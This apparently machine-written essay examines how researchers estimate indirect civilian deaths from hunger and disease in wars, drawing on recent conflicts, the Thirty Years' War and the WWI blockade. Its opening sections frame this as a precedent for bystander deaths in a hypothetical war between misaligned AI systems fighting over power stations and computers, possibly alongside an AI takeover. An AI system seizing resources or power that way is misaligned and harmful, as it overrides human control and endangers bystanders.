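# Civilian deaths in total war as a precedent for harm to bystanders in wars between AI systems

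## How deaths in war are counted, and why the ratio matters

Wars kill civilians through violence and also through hunger and disease, because fighting destroys crops and clinics, fouls the water supply and drives people from their homes. In many large wars, hunger and disease killed more civilians than weapons did. Epidemiologists and aid agencies have tried for decades to count the deaths from hunger and disease, and they often express the result as a ratio to deaths from violence.

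Some writers on AI risk fear that powerful AI systems could fight one another and that people would die even if no system meant to harm them, much as villagers starve when two armies strip the same valley of grain. Past wars might help us estimate how many people would die this way if the ratio held steady from war to war, because anyone who could guess the number of deaths from violence could then multiply to get the other deaths.

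A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In a war between AI systems, misaligned AIs would choose the aims and direct the force themselves, for example when two of them compete for the same power stations and computers. This differs from a war in which governments fight each other with AI-guided weapons, because humans still decide what that war is for. It also differs from an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans, though a war between AI systems could come before or after a takeover. No war between AI systems has happened, so any estimate of its death toll has to draw on wars between people.

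Some of the precedents come from total wars, in which states turn most of their economy and population to fighting and treat the enemy's economy as a target. Railways, power stations and farms supply both soldiers and civilians, so attacking the war economy also destroys what keeps civilians alive. A bystander is a person who belongs to no warring party and whose death serves no party's aim. This is a narrower category than "civilian". A munitions worker in an enemy city is a civilian, but in a total war her death may well serve the other side's aim. A refugee who dies of cholera far from the front is a bystander.

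A direct death is a death from violence in war, such as a bullet, bomb or massacre. An indirect death is a non-violent death, usually from hunger or disease, that would not have happened without the war. Researchers don't always follow this division. Some count accidents as direct deaths, and a diagram in *Beyond the Battlefield* (Alda and Mc Evoy, 2017) lists homicides and suicides as indirect ones. Roberts (2010) complained that published figures for civilian casualties often don't make clear whether they cover the killed, the injured or those who died later of disease and lawlessness. The ratio of indirect to direct deaths also depends on whether soldiers are included in the direct deaths, since leaving them out makes it higher.

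Baseline mortality is the death rate that would be expected without the war. Excess mortality is all deaths above that baseline, both direct and indirect. Nobody can observe the baseline, because the war happened. Murray, King and colleagues (2002) stressed this in *Armed conflict as a public health problem*, and inferred from it that a war's indirect toll can be negative if the war brings down a regime whose policies were killing people faster than the aftermath does.

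### From death rates to a ratio

Two formulas do all the work.

Excess deaths = (wartime death rate − baseline death rate) × population × time

Indirect-to-direct ratio = (excess deaths − direct deaths) ÷ direct deaths

A hypothetical country of one million people, soldiers included, fights a two-year war. In peacetime, 10 of every 1,000 people die each year; during the war, 16 do. The excess is 6 per 1,000, which is 6,000 deaths a year and 12,000 over the war. Weapons killed 2,000 of these people and the other 10,000 died indirectly, so the ratio of indirect to direct deaths is 5.

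If the country was poorer than the researchers thought, and 14 of every 1,000 people would have died each year anyway, the excess falls to 2 per 1,000 a year, or 4,000 deaths over the war. Subtracting the same 2,000 direct deaths leaves 2,000 indirect ones, so the ratio is 1, even though the same number of people died. With a baseline of 15 the ratio would be zero, and with anything higher it would be negative.

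Errors in the count of direct deaths matter just as much, because the formula uses that count in both the numerator and the denominator. *Behind the numbers*, a 2005 Small Arms Survey chapter on conflict deaths, estimated that the true number of direct deaths was probably two to four times the number in global datasets, which depend on incomplete press coverage. In the invented war, with the baseline back at 10, doubling direct deaths to 4,000 lowers the ratio from 5 to 2, and quadrupling them to 8,000 lowers it to 0.5. If weapons kill nobody, the ratio is undefined, however many people starve. AI systems that aimed nearly all their fire at each other's machines would come close to that case.

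The wartime death rate usually comes from a retrospective mortality survey, in which interviewers visit a sample of households and ask who has died since a given date and how. In West Darfur in 2004, surveyors recorded 142 deaths over two months in a sample of 7,996 people. That is 8.9 deaths per 1,000 people a month, compared with the 1.3 to 1.5 expected in parts of sub-Saharan Africa at peace. The gap is so wide that a small error in the expected rate hardly affects the estimate of excess deaths. In Makamba Province in Burundi, the wartime rate was only 2.0, so using an expected rate of 1.5 instead of 1.3 reduced the excess by more than a quarter, from 0.7 to 0.5.

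Such surveys have known weaknesses. People misremember dates, interviewers can seldom check the cause of death, and nobody is left to report the deaths in a household where everyone died. Samples are also often small. One survey of Iraq after the 2003 invasion estimated the whole country's pre-war death rate from 46 deaths. Records from hospitals and registry offices are better evidence where those places still operate, but war tends to close them.

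Aid workers also use these rates to decide when a crisis is an emergency. By one common rule, an emergency begins when the death rate doubles. In the invented war the rate rose from 10 to 16, which is less than double, so the war would not count as an emergency under this rule even though 12,000 people died.

Estimates of excess deaths in war can depend on a small difference between the wartime death rate and the baseline. *The Many Victims of War*, the chapter on indirect deaths in the Geneva Declaration Secretariat's *Global Burden of Armed Violence* (2008), includes a case study of southern Sudan. For two of the three regions it covers, the case study assumed a wartime rate of 0.58 deaths per 10,000 people a day and a baseline of 0.5, which yields about 88,000 excess deaths between 1999 and 2005. If the researchers had set the baseline at 0.58, their estimate for those two regions would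 have been zero. They described their calculations as "on the edge of feasibility".

Another way to estimate the baseline is from population growth, as researchers did for Sierra Leone's civil war. They projected how many people the country would have had in 2002 without the war, assuming growth of 1.96 per cent a year, and subtracted the actual population. After a correction for migration, about 462,000 people were missing. Some 26,700 had died by violence, so the ratio of indirect to violent deaths was about 16, soldiers included. The researchers then tried a growth rate of 1.4 per cent, the lowest anyone had measured there, though they thought it unrealistic. This raised the share of violent deaths from 6 per cent to about a quarter and lowered the ratio to about 3. If couples had fewer children during the war, the method would also count children who were never born as missing, a problem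 the researchers did not test.

The baseline death rate can also change during a war. *Press Conference to Launch Report on ‘Shrinking Costs of War’* (2010), a United Nations summary of the study's launch, reported that wartime deaths from violence and disease together had fallen. But when vaccines and clean water are spreading, the peacetime death rate falls every year, so a country can end a war with a lower death rate than it began with and still have lost many people who would have survived in peacetime. If the baseline in the invented country would have fallen from 10 to 8 without the war, the excess is 16,000 deaths and the ratio is 7.

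### Cause and intent

The ratio sorts deaths by cause but not by whether anyone meant the victims to die, so deaths need to be classified by both.

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | Soldiers massacre the people of a village | A bomb aimed at a barracks kills the family next door |
| **Indirect** | An army besieges a city and starves it on purpose | Fighting closes a road, and a child with measles never reaches the clinic |

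Indirect deaths in war can be deliberate. The victims of a siege famine are counted as indirect deaths because they die of hunger, but the besieging army wants them to die. The encyclopedia article *Warfare* describes food deprivation as an increasingly common weapon and gives southern Sudan as its example. Armed factions on all sides obstructed food aid there, and during 1993 death rates rose as high as fifteen times those in periods without famine.

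*The Many Victims of War* argues that the distinction between violent and non-violent death is morally irrelevant, because either way people died who would otherwise have lived. That seems right for measuring a war's human toll. The question about AI systems is narrower because it supposes fighters with no wish to harm people, so only the deaths in the right-hand column of the table are comparable. These include both violent and non-violent deaths, since a person can be a bystander to a stray missile as well as to an epidemic. Deaths that a commander foresaw but did not want belong in the same column. There will be many of them, because an army that destroys a power station can usually predict how this will affect the hospitals that depend on it.

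A high ratio is poor evidence that a war was deadly to bystanders, because a deliberate famine raises it just as an accidental epidemic does. In the southern Sudan case study, almost all of the excess deaths are indirect, but it also reports that combatants often denied or purposely obstructed food aid. The study does not estimate how many of the 427,000 deaths were intended. A household survey could hardly do so, since relatives can report that someone starved but seldom know whether a commander intended it.

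### Nine to one and four to one

During the 1990s, writers on war and health often repeated that nine people died indirectly for every one who died directly. Murray and colleagues, a group from the World Health Organization and Harvard, traced the figure to its original citation, which reported no empirical basis for it. They declined to estimate indirect deaths globally because the evidence was too thin. The one statistical assessment they cited gave a far lower ratio, though it measured years of healthy life lost rather than deaths. It found that in 1999 the lingering indirect effects of the wars of 1991 to 1997 caused about as much of this loss as the direct effects of all the wars then under way.

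Estimates of direct deaths also vary widely. For the ten deadliest conflicts of the 1990s, published totals ranged from 1.44 million to 7.37 million. A ratio calculated from these totals could therefore vary about fivefold depending on the source.

The four-to-one figure is better sourced. *The Many Victims of War* collected and compared estimates for 13 conflicts. It counts all violent deaths as direct deaths, including those of soldiers where the underlying sources recorded them.

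| Conflict | Indirect share of excess deaths | Indirect deaths per direct death | Total deaths, direct and indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 1991–2002 | 94% | 15.7 | 462,000 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, 1998–2002 | over 90% | 9.0 | 3,300,000 |
| South Sudan, 1999–2005 | over 90% | 9.0 | 427,000 |
| Angola, 1975–2002 | 89% | 8.1 | 1,500,000 |
| Liberia, 1989–96 | 86% | 6.1 | 175,000 |
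| Northern Uganda, 2005 | 85% | 5.6 | 26,000 |
| Congo-Brazzaville, Pool region, 2003 | 83% | 4.8 | not given |
| East Timor, 1974–99 | 82% | 4.6 | 103,000 |
| Burundi, 1993–2003 | 78% | 3.5 | 300,000 |
| Iraq, 1991 | 77% | 3.3 | 144,500 |
| Iraq, 2003–07 | 63% | 3.0 | 347,000 |
| Darfur, 2003–05 | 69% | 2.3 | 142,000 |
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | 0% | none | 12,000 |

From this the chapter concluded that in most recent conflicts with good data, between 3 and 15 people had died indirectly for each direct death, and it proposed 4 to 1 as a reasonable average. The chapter did not calculate this average, but defended it in a note as a "qualitative assessment" of the main wars then under way. It called the ratio conservative, and 4 is slightly below the table's middle value of 4.8. The chapter used the ratio only to estimate the order of magnitude of indirect deaths. Incident reports gave about 52,000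 direct deaths a year between 2004 and 2007, which the chapter multiplied by four and rounded down to "at least 200,000" indirect deaths a year.

Several rows are less certain than their decimals imply. Sierra Leone's ratio, the highest in the range, falls from 16 to 3 with a different growth rate. South Sudan's 9.0 is a minimum, calculated from "over 90 per cent". The case study itself counted 1,381 violent deaths among 427,337 deaths, a ratio of about 300 to 1, and even if it missed nine in ten violent deaths, the ratio would be about 30 to 1. Researchers still disagree about the baseline used for Congo. Kosovo is listed as zero because the surveyors found more violent deaths than excess deaths, which gives a negative ratio, as in the invented example. The chapter attributed this to small numbers and to violent deaths already included in the baseline.

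The row for Iraq after 2003 is inconsistent. It lists 63 per cent of deaths as indirect, which implies 1.7 indirect deaths for each direct one, but the next column gives a ratio of 3.0. The 3.0 comes from dividing 259,000 indirect deaths by the 87,185 violent deaths in incident reports. The survey that produced the 259,000 also found 151,000 violent deaths, and using that figure instead gives 1.7. Dividing the chapter's own preferred estimate of about 150,000 indirect deaths by the incident-report count also gives 1.7. A household survey published in 2006, covering roughly the same forty months as the one behind the 151,000, found a much lower ratio, with 601,000 violent deaths and 54,000 non-violent ones, or about one indirect death for every eleven direct. Both surveys counted combatants as well as civilians. The later survey reached five times as many homes and deserves more trust, but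 it was not yet available in 2007, so a ratio chosen for Iraq then would have been wrong.

Kopel, Gallant and Eisen (2010), in *How Many Global Deaths from Arms?*, accused the report of almost always accepting the higher casualty estimates, and its compilers of refusing to release their calculations. They opposed the arms treaty that campaigners were using the report to promote, so they had an interest in a lower number. They also argued that indirect deaths are due more to abuse by governments than to weapons. This claim concerns who is to blame, and it would shift deaths towards the left-hand column of the two-by-two table without changing the ratio.

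Newer estimates still disagree. *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations* (Jawad, Hone and colleagues, 2020) used a regression on 193 countries from 1990 to 2017 instead of field surveys of particular wars. It removes battle deaths from each country's death rates, compares the rates in years with more and less conflict, and treats the remaining difference as the indirect effect of war. A later overview, *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment*, gives the total as 29.4 million indirect deaths, about a million a year, and compares this with some 50,000 recorded direct deaths a year, which would be a ratio of roughly 20 to 1. But the two numbers are not closely comparable, because the million is a modelled figure for civilians, while the 50,000 is a count of recorded deaths that includes soldiers and covers only conflicts that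 involved a government.

Evidence from Darfur suggests that better data would not produce a single ratio of indirect to direct deaths. Researchers have studied the war there unusually closely, and the ratio varied even within that one war. Alda and Mc Evoy reviewed the successive estimates, which count both fighters and civilians. Early studies, some of them based on the same two sets of interviews, gave about 1, 2 or 2.4 indirect deaths per direct death. In 2010 a far larger analysis pooled 107 surveys and found between 2.4 and 3.8 for the war as a whole, depending on the baseline. The ratio varied much more over time. In the first months violent deaths outnumbered indirect ones by almost three to one. From April to December 2004 there were four or five indirect deaths for each violent one, and from mid-2006 there were ten or more. The killing had slowed while people went on dying in the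 camps. The ratio also varied by place. In the Small Arms Survey's figures for 2004, 87 per cent of the excess deaths in the town of Murnei were violent, compared with about 10 per cent in El Geneina, also in Darfur.

Alda and Mc Evoy concluded that indirect deaths in Darfur did not rise and fall with the violence, and seemed to depend more on recent displacement and on whether aid reached people. If they are right, multiplying direct deaths by four, or by any other constant, is the wrong way to estimate indirect deaths in a single war, even if it works as a rough global estimate. The 13 conflicts are also an unusual sample for this purpose, because most were civil wars in poor countries, where few people had a clinic or a safe well to lose, and none was a total war between great powers.

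## The Thirty Years' War, 1618–1648: plague and hunger

The Thirty Years' War began as a revolt in Bohemia against the Habsburg emperor and drew in Spain, Denmark, Sweden and France. Most of the fighting took place in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mainly German states. It was not a total war in the sense used here, because even at the end the armies had only about 210,000 soldiers, less than 2 per cent of the pre-war German population. But great powers fought it, and it killed an enormous number of civilians, although soldiers seem to have killed few of them with weapons.

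### How large the loss was

The German historian Günther Franz compared local population studies from across the country and concluded in 1940 that about 40 per cent of the rural population and 33 per cent of townspeople had fallen victim to the war and epidemics. Germany had perhaps 15 million people in 1618, so these percentages imply a loss of nearly 6 million. Outram (2001), in *The Socio-Economic Relations of Warfare and the Military Mortality Crises*, pointed out that "fallen victim" misdescribes what Franz measured. Franz subtracted post-war populations from pre-war ones, so his totals include emigrants and children who were never born as well as the dead.

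Critics writing in English attacked Franz's figures, and for many years writers on the war usually repeated a lower loss of 15 or 20 per cent. Outram looked for the origin of the lower range and found no calculation behind it. A standard chapter on the war cites an atlas of population history, and the atlas cites Franz's critics, none of whom had produced an estimate by a clear method. The nine-to-one ratio of the 1990s spread in much the same way, through citations that led back to no clear calculation.

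Franz's critics had good objections. Many of his local studies counted households, so if households grew larger during the war, the counts would overstate the fall in population. He extrapolated from villages to whole regions by judgement, and his villages may have been among the worst hit. Many of the records were tax surveys, and taxpayers had a reason to understate their numbers. Outram replied that households would have had to grow improbably large to explain the whole loss, that tax collectors knew about the understatement and had a reason to correct for it, and that nobody had produced data showing a bias towards the worst-hit villages.

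Another check doesn't depend on tax records. Edward Eckert, a historian of plague, used 807 parish registers and other local records to estimate mortality in five German provinces between 1631 and 1636, the worst years of the war. He concluded that his estimates were of the same order of magnitude as Franz's losses. This agreement is evidence of a catastrophe, but the test is loose, since losses of 20 per cent and 40 per cent are also of the same order of magnitude.

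Historians still use both figures. *‘If you make the people run away, you will starve’*, an article on the war's refugees, gives 15 to 20 per cent as the more recent estimate. *Estimated Casualties during the Thirty Years’ War* (2025), a map from German History in Documents and Images, still draws on Franz, along with a 2022 study of the German economy.

### Deaths from weapons

Some published estimates put battle deaths on all sides above two million, which would explain much of the loss. They are based on a method devised by the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin, who applied the casualty rates of major battles to the full strength of the armies in every year of the war, as if each army fought one such battle a year with all its men. This gave 1,075,000 casualties for the German side alone.

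Outram thought this far too high. The major battles involved only 30,000 to 70,000 men, and Sorokin's casualties included the wounded. If a quarter of those casualties died, German battle deaths come to roughly 250,000. Boris Urlanis, who studied war losses across several centuries, suggested that nearly 200,000 soldiers of all nations died in battle and twice as many from disease. Outram concluded that, on any of these estimates, military deaths were no more than about 5 per cent of the German loss. In a footnote he allowed that a third or more of casualties may have died, which would raise the share to about 6 per cent.

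The article on refugees puts total deaths at five million and the civilian share at just under two-thirds. That implies more than 1.6 million military deaths, nearly three times Urlanis's total for battle and disease combined. The difference is too large to explain by rounding. It affects the count of direct deaths less than its size suggests, because disease also killed soldiers, and by Urlanis's count it killed twice as many as battle did.

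Parish registers record few murdered civilians. In Landsberg am Lech, a Bavarian town, Swedish soldiers killed 30 in 1632 and 1633. Other registers list 40 killed by soldiers in Bayreuth, 13 in Monheim and 7 in Weiden. These numbers are small compared with deaths from epidemics, but four towns are too few to estimate a national total, and they don't include Magdeburg, which an imperial army sacked in 1631.

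These figures allow only a rough calculation of the ratio of indirect to direct deaths. If we count the 250,000 German battle deaths as the direct deaths, Franz's loss of 6 million would give about 23 indirect deaths, including those of soldiers, for each direct one. A loss of 15 per cent would give 8. Neither is a true ratio, because the direct deaths omit murdered civilians and a fall in population is not the same as excess deaths.

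### Reports of plague and hunger

To find out what killed the others, Outram used a catalogue of mass deaths in Germany between 1600 and 1650. Gottfried Lammert compiled it in 1890 from chronicles, local histories, and town and church records. Outram sampled one in four page references from the catalogue's index of places and noted the cause given in each report. He found 348 reports for 1618 to 1648.

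| Reported cause | Reports | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Plague | 224 | 64% |
| Hunger | 43 | 12% |
| Typhus and similar fevers | 15 | 4% |
| Smallpox, measles and similar diseases | 9 | 3% |
| Military action | 9 | 3% |
| Dysentery | 8 | 2% |
| Unknown and other | 40 | 12% |

These are shares of reports, not of deaths. A plague report from a village counts the same as one from Augsburg, which buried nearly 11,000 people in 1634 and 1635. Outram concludes from the sample that plague and hunger were the leading causes of death. That may well be true, but a count of reports can't establish it.

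Outram's classification of the reports also affects the result. When a report gave several causes, he recorded only the one he ranked highest, with hunger first and plague near the bottom, to make the changes brought by the war easier to see. A report of famine and plague together therefore counts as hunger. Lammert may have biased the catalogue the other way, since his main interest was epidemics. The 3 per cent for military action covers reports that blamed soldiers or plundering without explaining how people died, so it isn't a measure of killing.

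In the years before the war, the sample contains frequent reports of plague but none of hunger. Hunger first appears in 1623 and stays rare until Sweden enters the war. The sample has 2 reports of hunger in 1631, 5 in 1633, 9 in 1634 and 7 in 1635, and a great plague epidemic struck in the same years.

### Would these people have died anyway?

Plague returned to central Europe about once every ten years in this period, and harvests failed in peacetime too. Karl Kisskalt, who studied Bavarian parish registers, argued that plague would have caused most of the population loss even without the war. He pointed to Milan, Verona and Venice, where plague killed people on a similar scale between 1629 and 1631 although no army attacked or besieged them. Outram accepted that peacetime plague could be this deadly, but noted that northern Italy was at war in those years.

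For a peacetime baseline, Outram used the demographer Alberto Palloni's simulations of how a population changes over fifty years when crises strike at random. In the harshest version, crises come on average ten times a century, last five years and raise the death rate by 80 to 90 per cent, and the population shrinks by 37 per cent. In the mildest, crises come three times a century, last two years and raise the death rate by about a fifth, and the population grows by 3 per cent. Outram reasoned that peacetime Germany lay between the two and took the midpoint, a loss of 17 per cent over fifty years. Germany actually lost about 40 per cent in thirty years, so he concluded that the war must have caused much of the loss.

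This test has two weaknesses. Outram called the limits "uncomfortably wide", and the harsher one, 37 per cent, is close to Franz's figure. The test also relies on Franz's estimate, which was disputed, as described earlier. If the real loss was 15 to 20 per cent, it was about the same as the peacetime midpoint, although over thirty years instead of fifty, and the war could have added rather little.

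The harvest records are better evidence that the war helped cause the hunger. Bad weather produced poor harvests between 1622 and 1628, and the harvest failed across Europe in 1635. But reports of hunger had already surged by 1634, when, according to Lammert, harvests were sufficient only where troops and mice had spared the fields. Reports continued after good harvests returned in 1637, and there were two more in 1648, when the harvest was generally good. Weather alone can't explain this pattern, though it must have made the hunger worse in 1635 and 1636.

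### Hunger and infection

Historians have usually explained such deaths by saying that war left people underfed and so more likely to die of disease. Outram went through the diseases in Lammert's catalogue and found little support for this. Plague killed the well-fed rich as well as the poor. The evidence linking typhus to poor diet came from experiments on rats, and crowding in cold, dirty quarters explained its epidemics better. The link with undernutrition was well established only for diarrhoeal diseases, mainly in young children, and dysentery made up just 2 per cent of the reports.

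His rejection of this explanation is strongest for plague, the dominant disease. Even for plague, he relied on historical observation because medical researchers had never thought the question worth studying. A catalogue of mass deaths is also likely to miss small children who died of diarrhoea a few at a time.

Outram argued instead that hunger and infection mostly killed people separately. His evidence on hunger came partly from the diary of William Crowne, who travelled up the Rhine with an English embassy in 1636. At Rüdesheim, Crowne saw starving people fight each other for food the ambassador handed out. At Mainz he saw others lying on dunghills, barely able to crawl to receive alms. Crowne regarded plague as an ordinary danger of travel, and his party slept on their boats to avoid infected towns. He described the people they fed as starving, not sick. But Crowne was only one traveller,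 and he passed through in the year after the great harvest failure.

Commanders sometimes starved people on purpose. Perhaps 8,000 died in the siege of Breda in 1625, and in 1632 the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus tried to devastate Bavaria so that it could not supply his enemies. But many sieges ended quickly in surrender, assault or withdrawal, and Outram found no evidence that such operations starved civilians often or on a large scale. If he is right, most of the famine deaths were unintended.

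People on the move spread the epidemics. Soldiers brought plague-infected fleas in their clothes and bedding into the houses where they lodged, and refugees carried fleas into the towns and home again. Armies of 200,000 men needed about 40,000 horses to move them and their baggage, as many as one historian estimates were used for all of Germany's inland road transport before the railways.

The epidemic of 1632 to 1637 began in the south and along the Rhine, moved down the rivers of Saxony into Brandenburg in 1636, reached the Oder in 1637 and died out on the Baltic coast in 1639. The armies moved in broadly the same directions. Eckert found that only 5 of some 800 parishes escaped a serious rise in deaths. In earlier epidemics, a loss of 10 to 15 per cent of a region's people was a severe crisis, but in this one losses of 40 per cent were common. Nothing suggests that plague had become deadlier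 to those who caught it, so Outram inferred that it had reached more places. The link to the armies rests on correlation, but it accounts for both the epidemic's route and the death toll.

### Why 15 million people could not feed 210,000 soldiers

Outram attributes the famine to a breakdown in relations between soldiers and civilians. The armies' demand for food is not enough to explain it. Camp followers may have outnumbered the soldiers several times over, but the military historian Martin van Creveld calculated that even an army of 60,000 on the march needed only a small part of what a well-farmed region produced.

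Early in the war, commanders often fed their armies by demanding regular payments in cash or goods from each community, and local leaders shared out the burden. The payments were heavy, but villagers could stay at home and go on farming. The system worked only where an army held territory long enough to run an administration. Gustavus Adolphus needed two years to build one, and two years later his successors lost the battle of Nördlingen and began to retreat. Armies that couldn't collect these payments seized what they needed. Peasants attacked the plunderers, and soldiers burned villages in revenge. Troops also began to destroy the food and livestock they couldn't carry away.

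Hesse-Kassel, a state in central Germany, went through each stage. When imperial troops arrived in 1623, their commander negotiated rules for supplying them, and the soldiers plundered but did not kill anyone. By 1626 the local administration was bankrupt and soldiers had killed four civilians. The parish of Grandenborn, which had buried no more than 25 people in any year since 1598, buried 187. From then on villagers fled as soon as they heard troops were coming. By the late 1630s, anyone soldiers caught in the open was likely to die.

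Flight contributed to both the famine and the epidemics, because people who fled left their fields unsown and crowded into walled towns. Strasbourg counted 9,812 adult refugees in January 1622, and Lammert recorded that a fifth of them died within a few months. In March 1636 the city authorities put the number of refugees at 30,000, a figure Outram doubted. When food ran out, the authorities expelled the refugees into a countryside that was already starving.

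The article on refugees shows that flight made further flight more likely. Armies based their demands on a village's size and did not reduce them when people left. Grandenborn shrank from 82 households in 1618 to 15 in 1639, and those who stayed complained that they still had to pay for the whole village. When they couldn't pay, soldiers plundered them, and more people left. Hans Heberle, a shoemaker, fled to the city of Ulm 28 times between 1631 and 1648.

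Soldiers went hungry too. In late 1635 imperial troops in Lorraine had to abandon their artillery because they had eaten the animals that pulled it. So commanders had a strong interest in keeping peasants alive and at work. Gustavus Adolphus issued articles of war to protect civilians, but he couldn't enforce them, because he had recruited mercenaries with the promise of plunder and they might desert if he punished them for taking it. Most of the resulting deaths were therefore foreseeable but unwanted. There were exceptions. Peter Hagendorf, a soldier in the imperial army, recorded that in 1635 his comrades harvested, trampled and burned the crops around Colmar to ruin them for the townspeople.

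### Other wars of the seventeenth century

Outram tested his explanation against the English Civil Wars, which had almost no effect on the size of the population. England was richer and its wars were shorter, but he gave more weight to how soldiers behaved. The armies included no mercenaries, soldiers had social ties with civilians, and atrocities were limited, so fewer people fled. Ireland after the rebellion of 1641 and Poland after the rebellion of 1648 seem to have lost people on roughly the same scale as Germany. In the follow-up article, *The Demographic Impact of Early Modern Warfare* (2002), Outram wrote that civilian deaths in the century's longer land wars had little to do with the fighting itself.

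Burial records from the Low Countries (roughly today's Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg) allow a more direct test. In *Estimating warfare-related civilian mortality in the early modern period* (2022), Bram van Besouw and Daniel Curtis compared adult burials between 1620 and 1699 with the location of military activity. Deaths rose clearly near the fighting, in a pattern that suggests local outbreaks of disease. In years with major epidemics, war added more deaths over a wider area, but the increase was about the same in proportion to the deaths normal for such years. Van Besouw and Curtis concluded that war raised mortality steadily over the century and seldom in sudden catastrophes.

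An earlier version of the study, a chapter written with Curtis in van Besouw's *On the Economic Consequences of Warfare in Early Modern Northwest Europe* (2019), used somewhat different data but gives an idea of the size of the effect. Burials rose 30 to 43 per cent above the local trend within 30 kilometres of a battle, siege or hostile occupation, and about 10 per cent between 90 and 120 kilometres away. Burials also rose a year later in places within 60 kilometres, as one would expect if armies left infections behind. Villages suffered at least as much as cities.

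If 3 to 5 people in every 100 died in a normal year, a rise of a third means 1 to 1.7 extra deaths per 100. The average place had fighting within 30 kilometres in about ten years of the century, so the extra deaths add up to about 10 to 17 per 100 inhabitants over the century. Parts of Germany lost more than that in a single epidemic. One likely reason for the difference is that the Low Countries imported grain in bulk, so fighting seldom led to widespread famine. The method probably also understates the effect, because it compares each year with the years just before and after it, and many of those were also war years in a region that was nearly always at war.

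Some places lost far more people than the averages suggest. In 1625, with fighting less than 20 kilometres away, the village of Minderhout buried about twenty times as many people as usual. But the plague of 1636 killed people across the region with no clear relation to how near the fighting was. Van Besouw and Curtis (2021), in *Replication files for 'Estimating warfare-related civilian mortality in the early modern period'*, likewise reported that during epidemics the extra deaths did not fall steadily with distance from the fighting. Burial records alone can't show whether armies had already carried the infection everywhere by then or it had come without them.

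## The First World War: blockade, famine and influenza

Imported grain had helped protect the Low Countries from famine in the seventeenth century. By 1914 Germany and other industrial countries also relied on food from overseas, which an enemy navy could cut off. The historian Antoine Prost counts about 10 million soldiers killed in the First World War (*War Losses*, 1914-1918-Online, 2014). Apart from the victims of the Armenian genocide and other massacres, civilians died mostly of hunger and disease, many of them far from any front. Near the end of the war an influenza pandemic killed more people than the fighting had, and historians disagree about whether to count its victims as war deaths.

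### How the blockade worked

In August 1914 Britain and France closed the sea routes between Germany and the oceans. Mines, submarines and coastal guns made it too dangerous to keep warships outside German ports, so the Royal Navy guarded the exits from the North Sea. According to *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (Kramer, 2020), one patrol held the English Channel, and a squadron that grew from 8 ships to 40 covered the waters between Scotland, Norway and Iceland. The squadron's crews stopped merchant ships and sent suspect ones to a British port, where customs officers recorded the cargo, its owner and its destination. A committee in London then released the ship, had the prohibited goods unloaded, or sent the case to a prize court. Informants in neutral countries supplied copies of cargo lists, so the navy knew which ships to look for.

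Germany's merchant ships disappeared from the oceans within a week, but neutral countries were harder to control. In the first year of the war, exports from New York to Germany fell from 90.7 million dollars to 5.8 million, while those to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from 20 million to 104 million, almost exactly making up the difference. Neutral farmers also sold their produce to Germany while their countrymen ate imported food. In the first half of 1916 the Netherlands sent Germany 5 million marks' worth of food a day.

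The Allies closed this gap slowly. They made agreements that held neutral imports of essential goods to pre-war quantities, and they persuaded the Dutch to limit their exports. After the United States joined the war in 1917, it put a nearly total embargo on the Netherlands. By 1918 Dutch food exports to Germany had fallen to nothing, and Germany's total imports were a fifth of their pre-war volume.

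### Why Germany ran short of food

In December 1914 a commission of German experts calculated that imports supplied 20 per cent of Germany's calories and 42 per cent of its fats. Some historians put the share of imported food at a third or more. The commission thought the country could hold out for many years if people changed their diet, but that depended on farms producing as much as before.

The German army took two-thirds of the men who worked on farms, as well as horses. In Westphalia the area planted with wheat fell by 32 per cent over the war, rye by 23 per cent and potatoes by 31 per cent, and Kramer sees no reason to think other regions did much better. The government set maximum prices for food, so farmers sold it privately instead of on the normal market. In the "turnip winter" of 1916–17, when potatoes ran out and city people lived on swedes, farmers in regions with a surplus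 hoarded potatoes or fed them to livestock.

Explosives and fertiliser both need nitrogen. Germany had bought all its saltpetre, a nitrogen compound, from Chile, and the war ended that trade. German chemists had recently learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and by the end of 1915 industry met 90 per cent of the demand for explosives but only 70 per cent of the demand from farms. Farms went short because munitions came first. Kramer nevertheless regards this as a success, and it was one compared with having no saltpetre at all.

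Kramer concludes that the blockade and other economic warfare caused at most half of Germany's food losses from external causes, and that internal causes probably did more damage than external ones. If both statements are right, the blockade caused less than a quarter of the shortage. Kramer based these shares on judgement rather than calculation. Although the blockade was practically total in 1918, Germans had more food than in 1917, which supports his conclusion. So does the example of Russia, which had exported food before the war but couldn't feed its cities in 1916.

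His argument is weaker on fats. Germany imported about 755,000 tons of fats and oils a year before the war and, by one count, 5,181 tons in 1917. Kramer points out that most of the oilseeds had come from British and French colonies, which would not have sold to an enemy even without a blockade. This reduces the navy's share of the blame but not the count of indirect deaths, because the war cut Germany off from those suppliers either way.

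### Two counts of the German dead

In December 1918 Germany's Reich Health Office reported that the blockade had killed 762,796 civilians. Its officials compared civilian deaths in each year of the war with the peacetime level and attributed the whole excess to the blockade.

| Year | Excess civilian deaths reported |
|---|---|
| 1915 | 88,235 |
| 1916 | 121,174 |
| 1917 | 259,627 |
| 1918 | 293,760 |

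The officials left out the influenza deaths of late 1918, although they believed that malnutrition had contributed to many of them. They also wrote before the year ended, so part of the 1918 figure must have been a projection. The German government wanted to show that the blockade was illegal, and the report's title called it contrary to international law. Even so, Britain, which had no reason to exaggerate, accepted more than 750,000 deaths in its official history of the blockade (Cundy, 2015).

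A study published in 1928 also measured civilian deaths above the pre-war level, and found 424,000. The study attributed them mainly to shortages of food and fuel in 1917 and 1918, and counted another 209,000 deaths from influenza separately. Influenza can't explain why the two totals differ. Adding the influenza deaths to the lower total gives 633,000, still 130,000 less than the higher total, which is supposed to exclude them. The difference must come from the number of deaths counted or from the baseline. The historian Jay Winter's more recent estimate of 478,500 is close to the lower total.

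Children's growth provides evidence that doesn't depend on death registers. Cox (2013), in *War, Blockades, and Hunger*, analysed 590,088 measurements of schoolchildren that doctors and teachers took across Germany between 1914 and 1924, with 1915 missing. The records give averages for groups of pupils, not individual children. Cox compared each year with 1914, allowing for age, sex, region and social class, as indicated by type of school.

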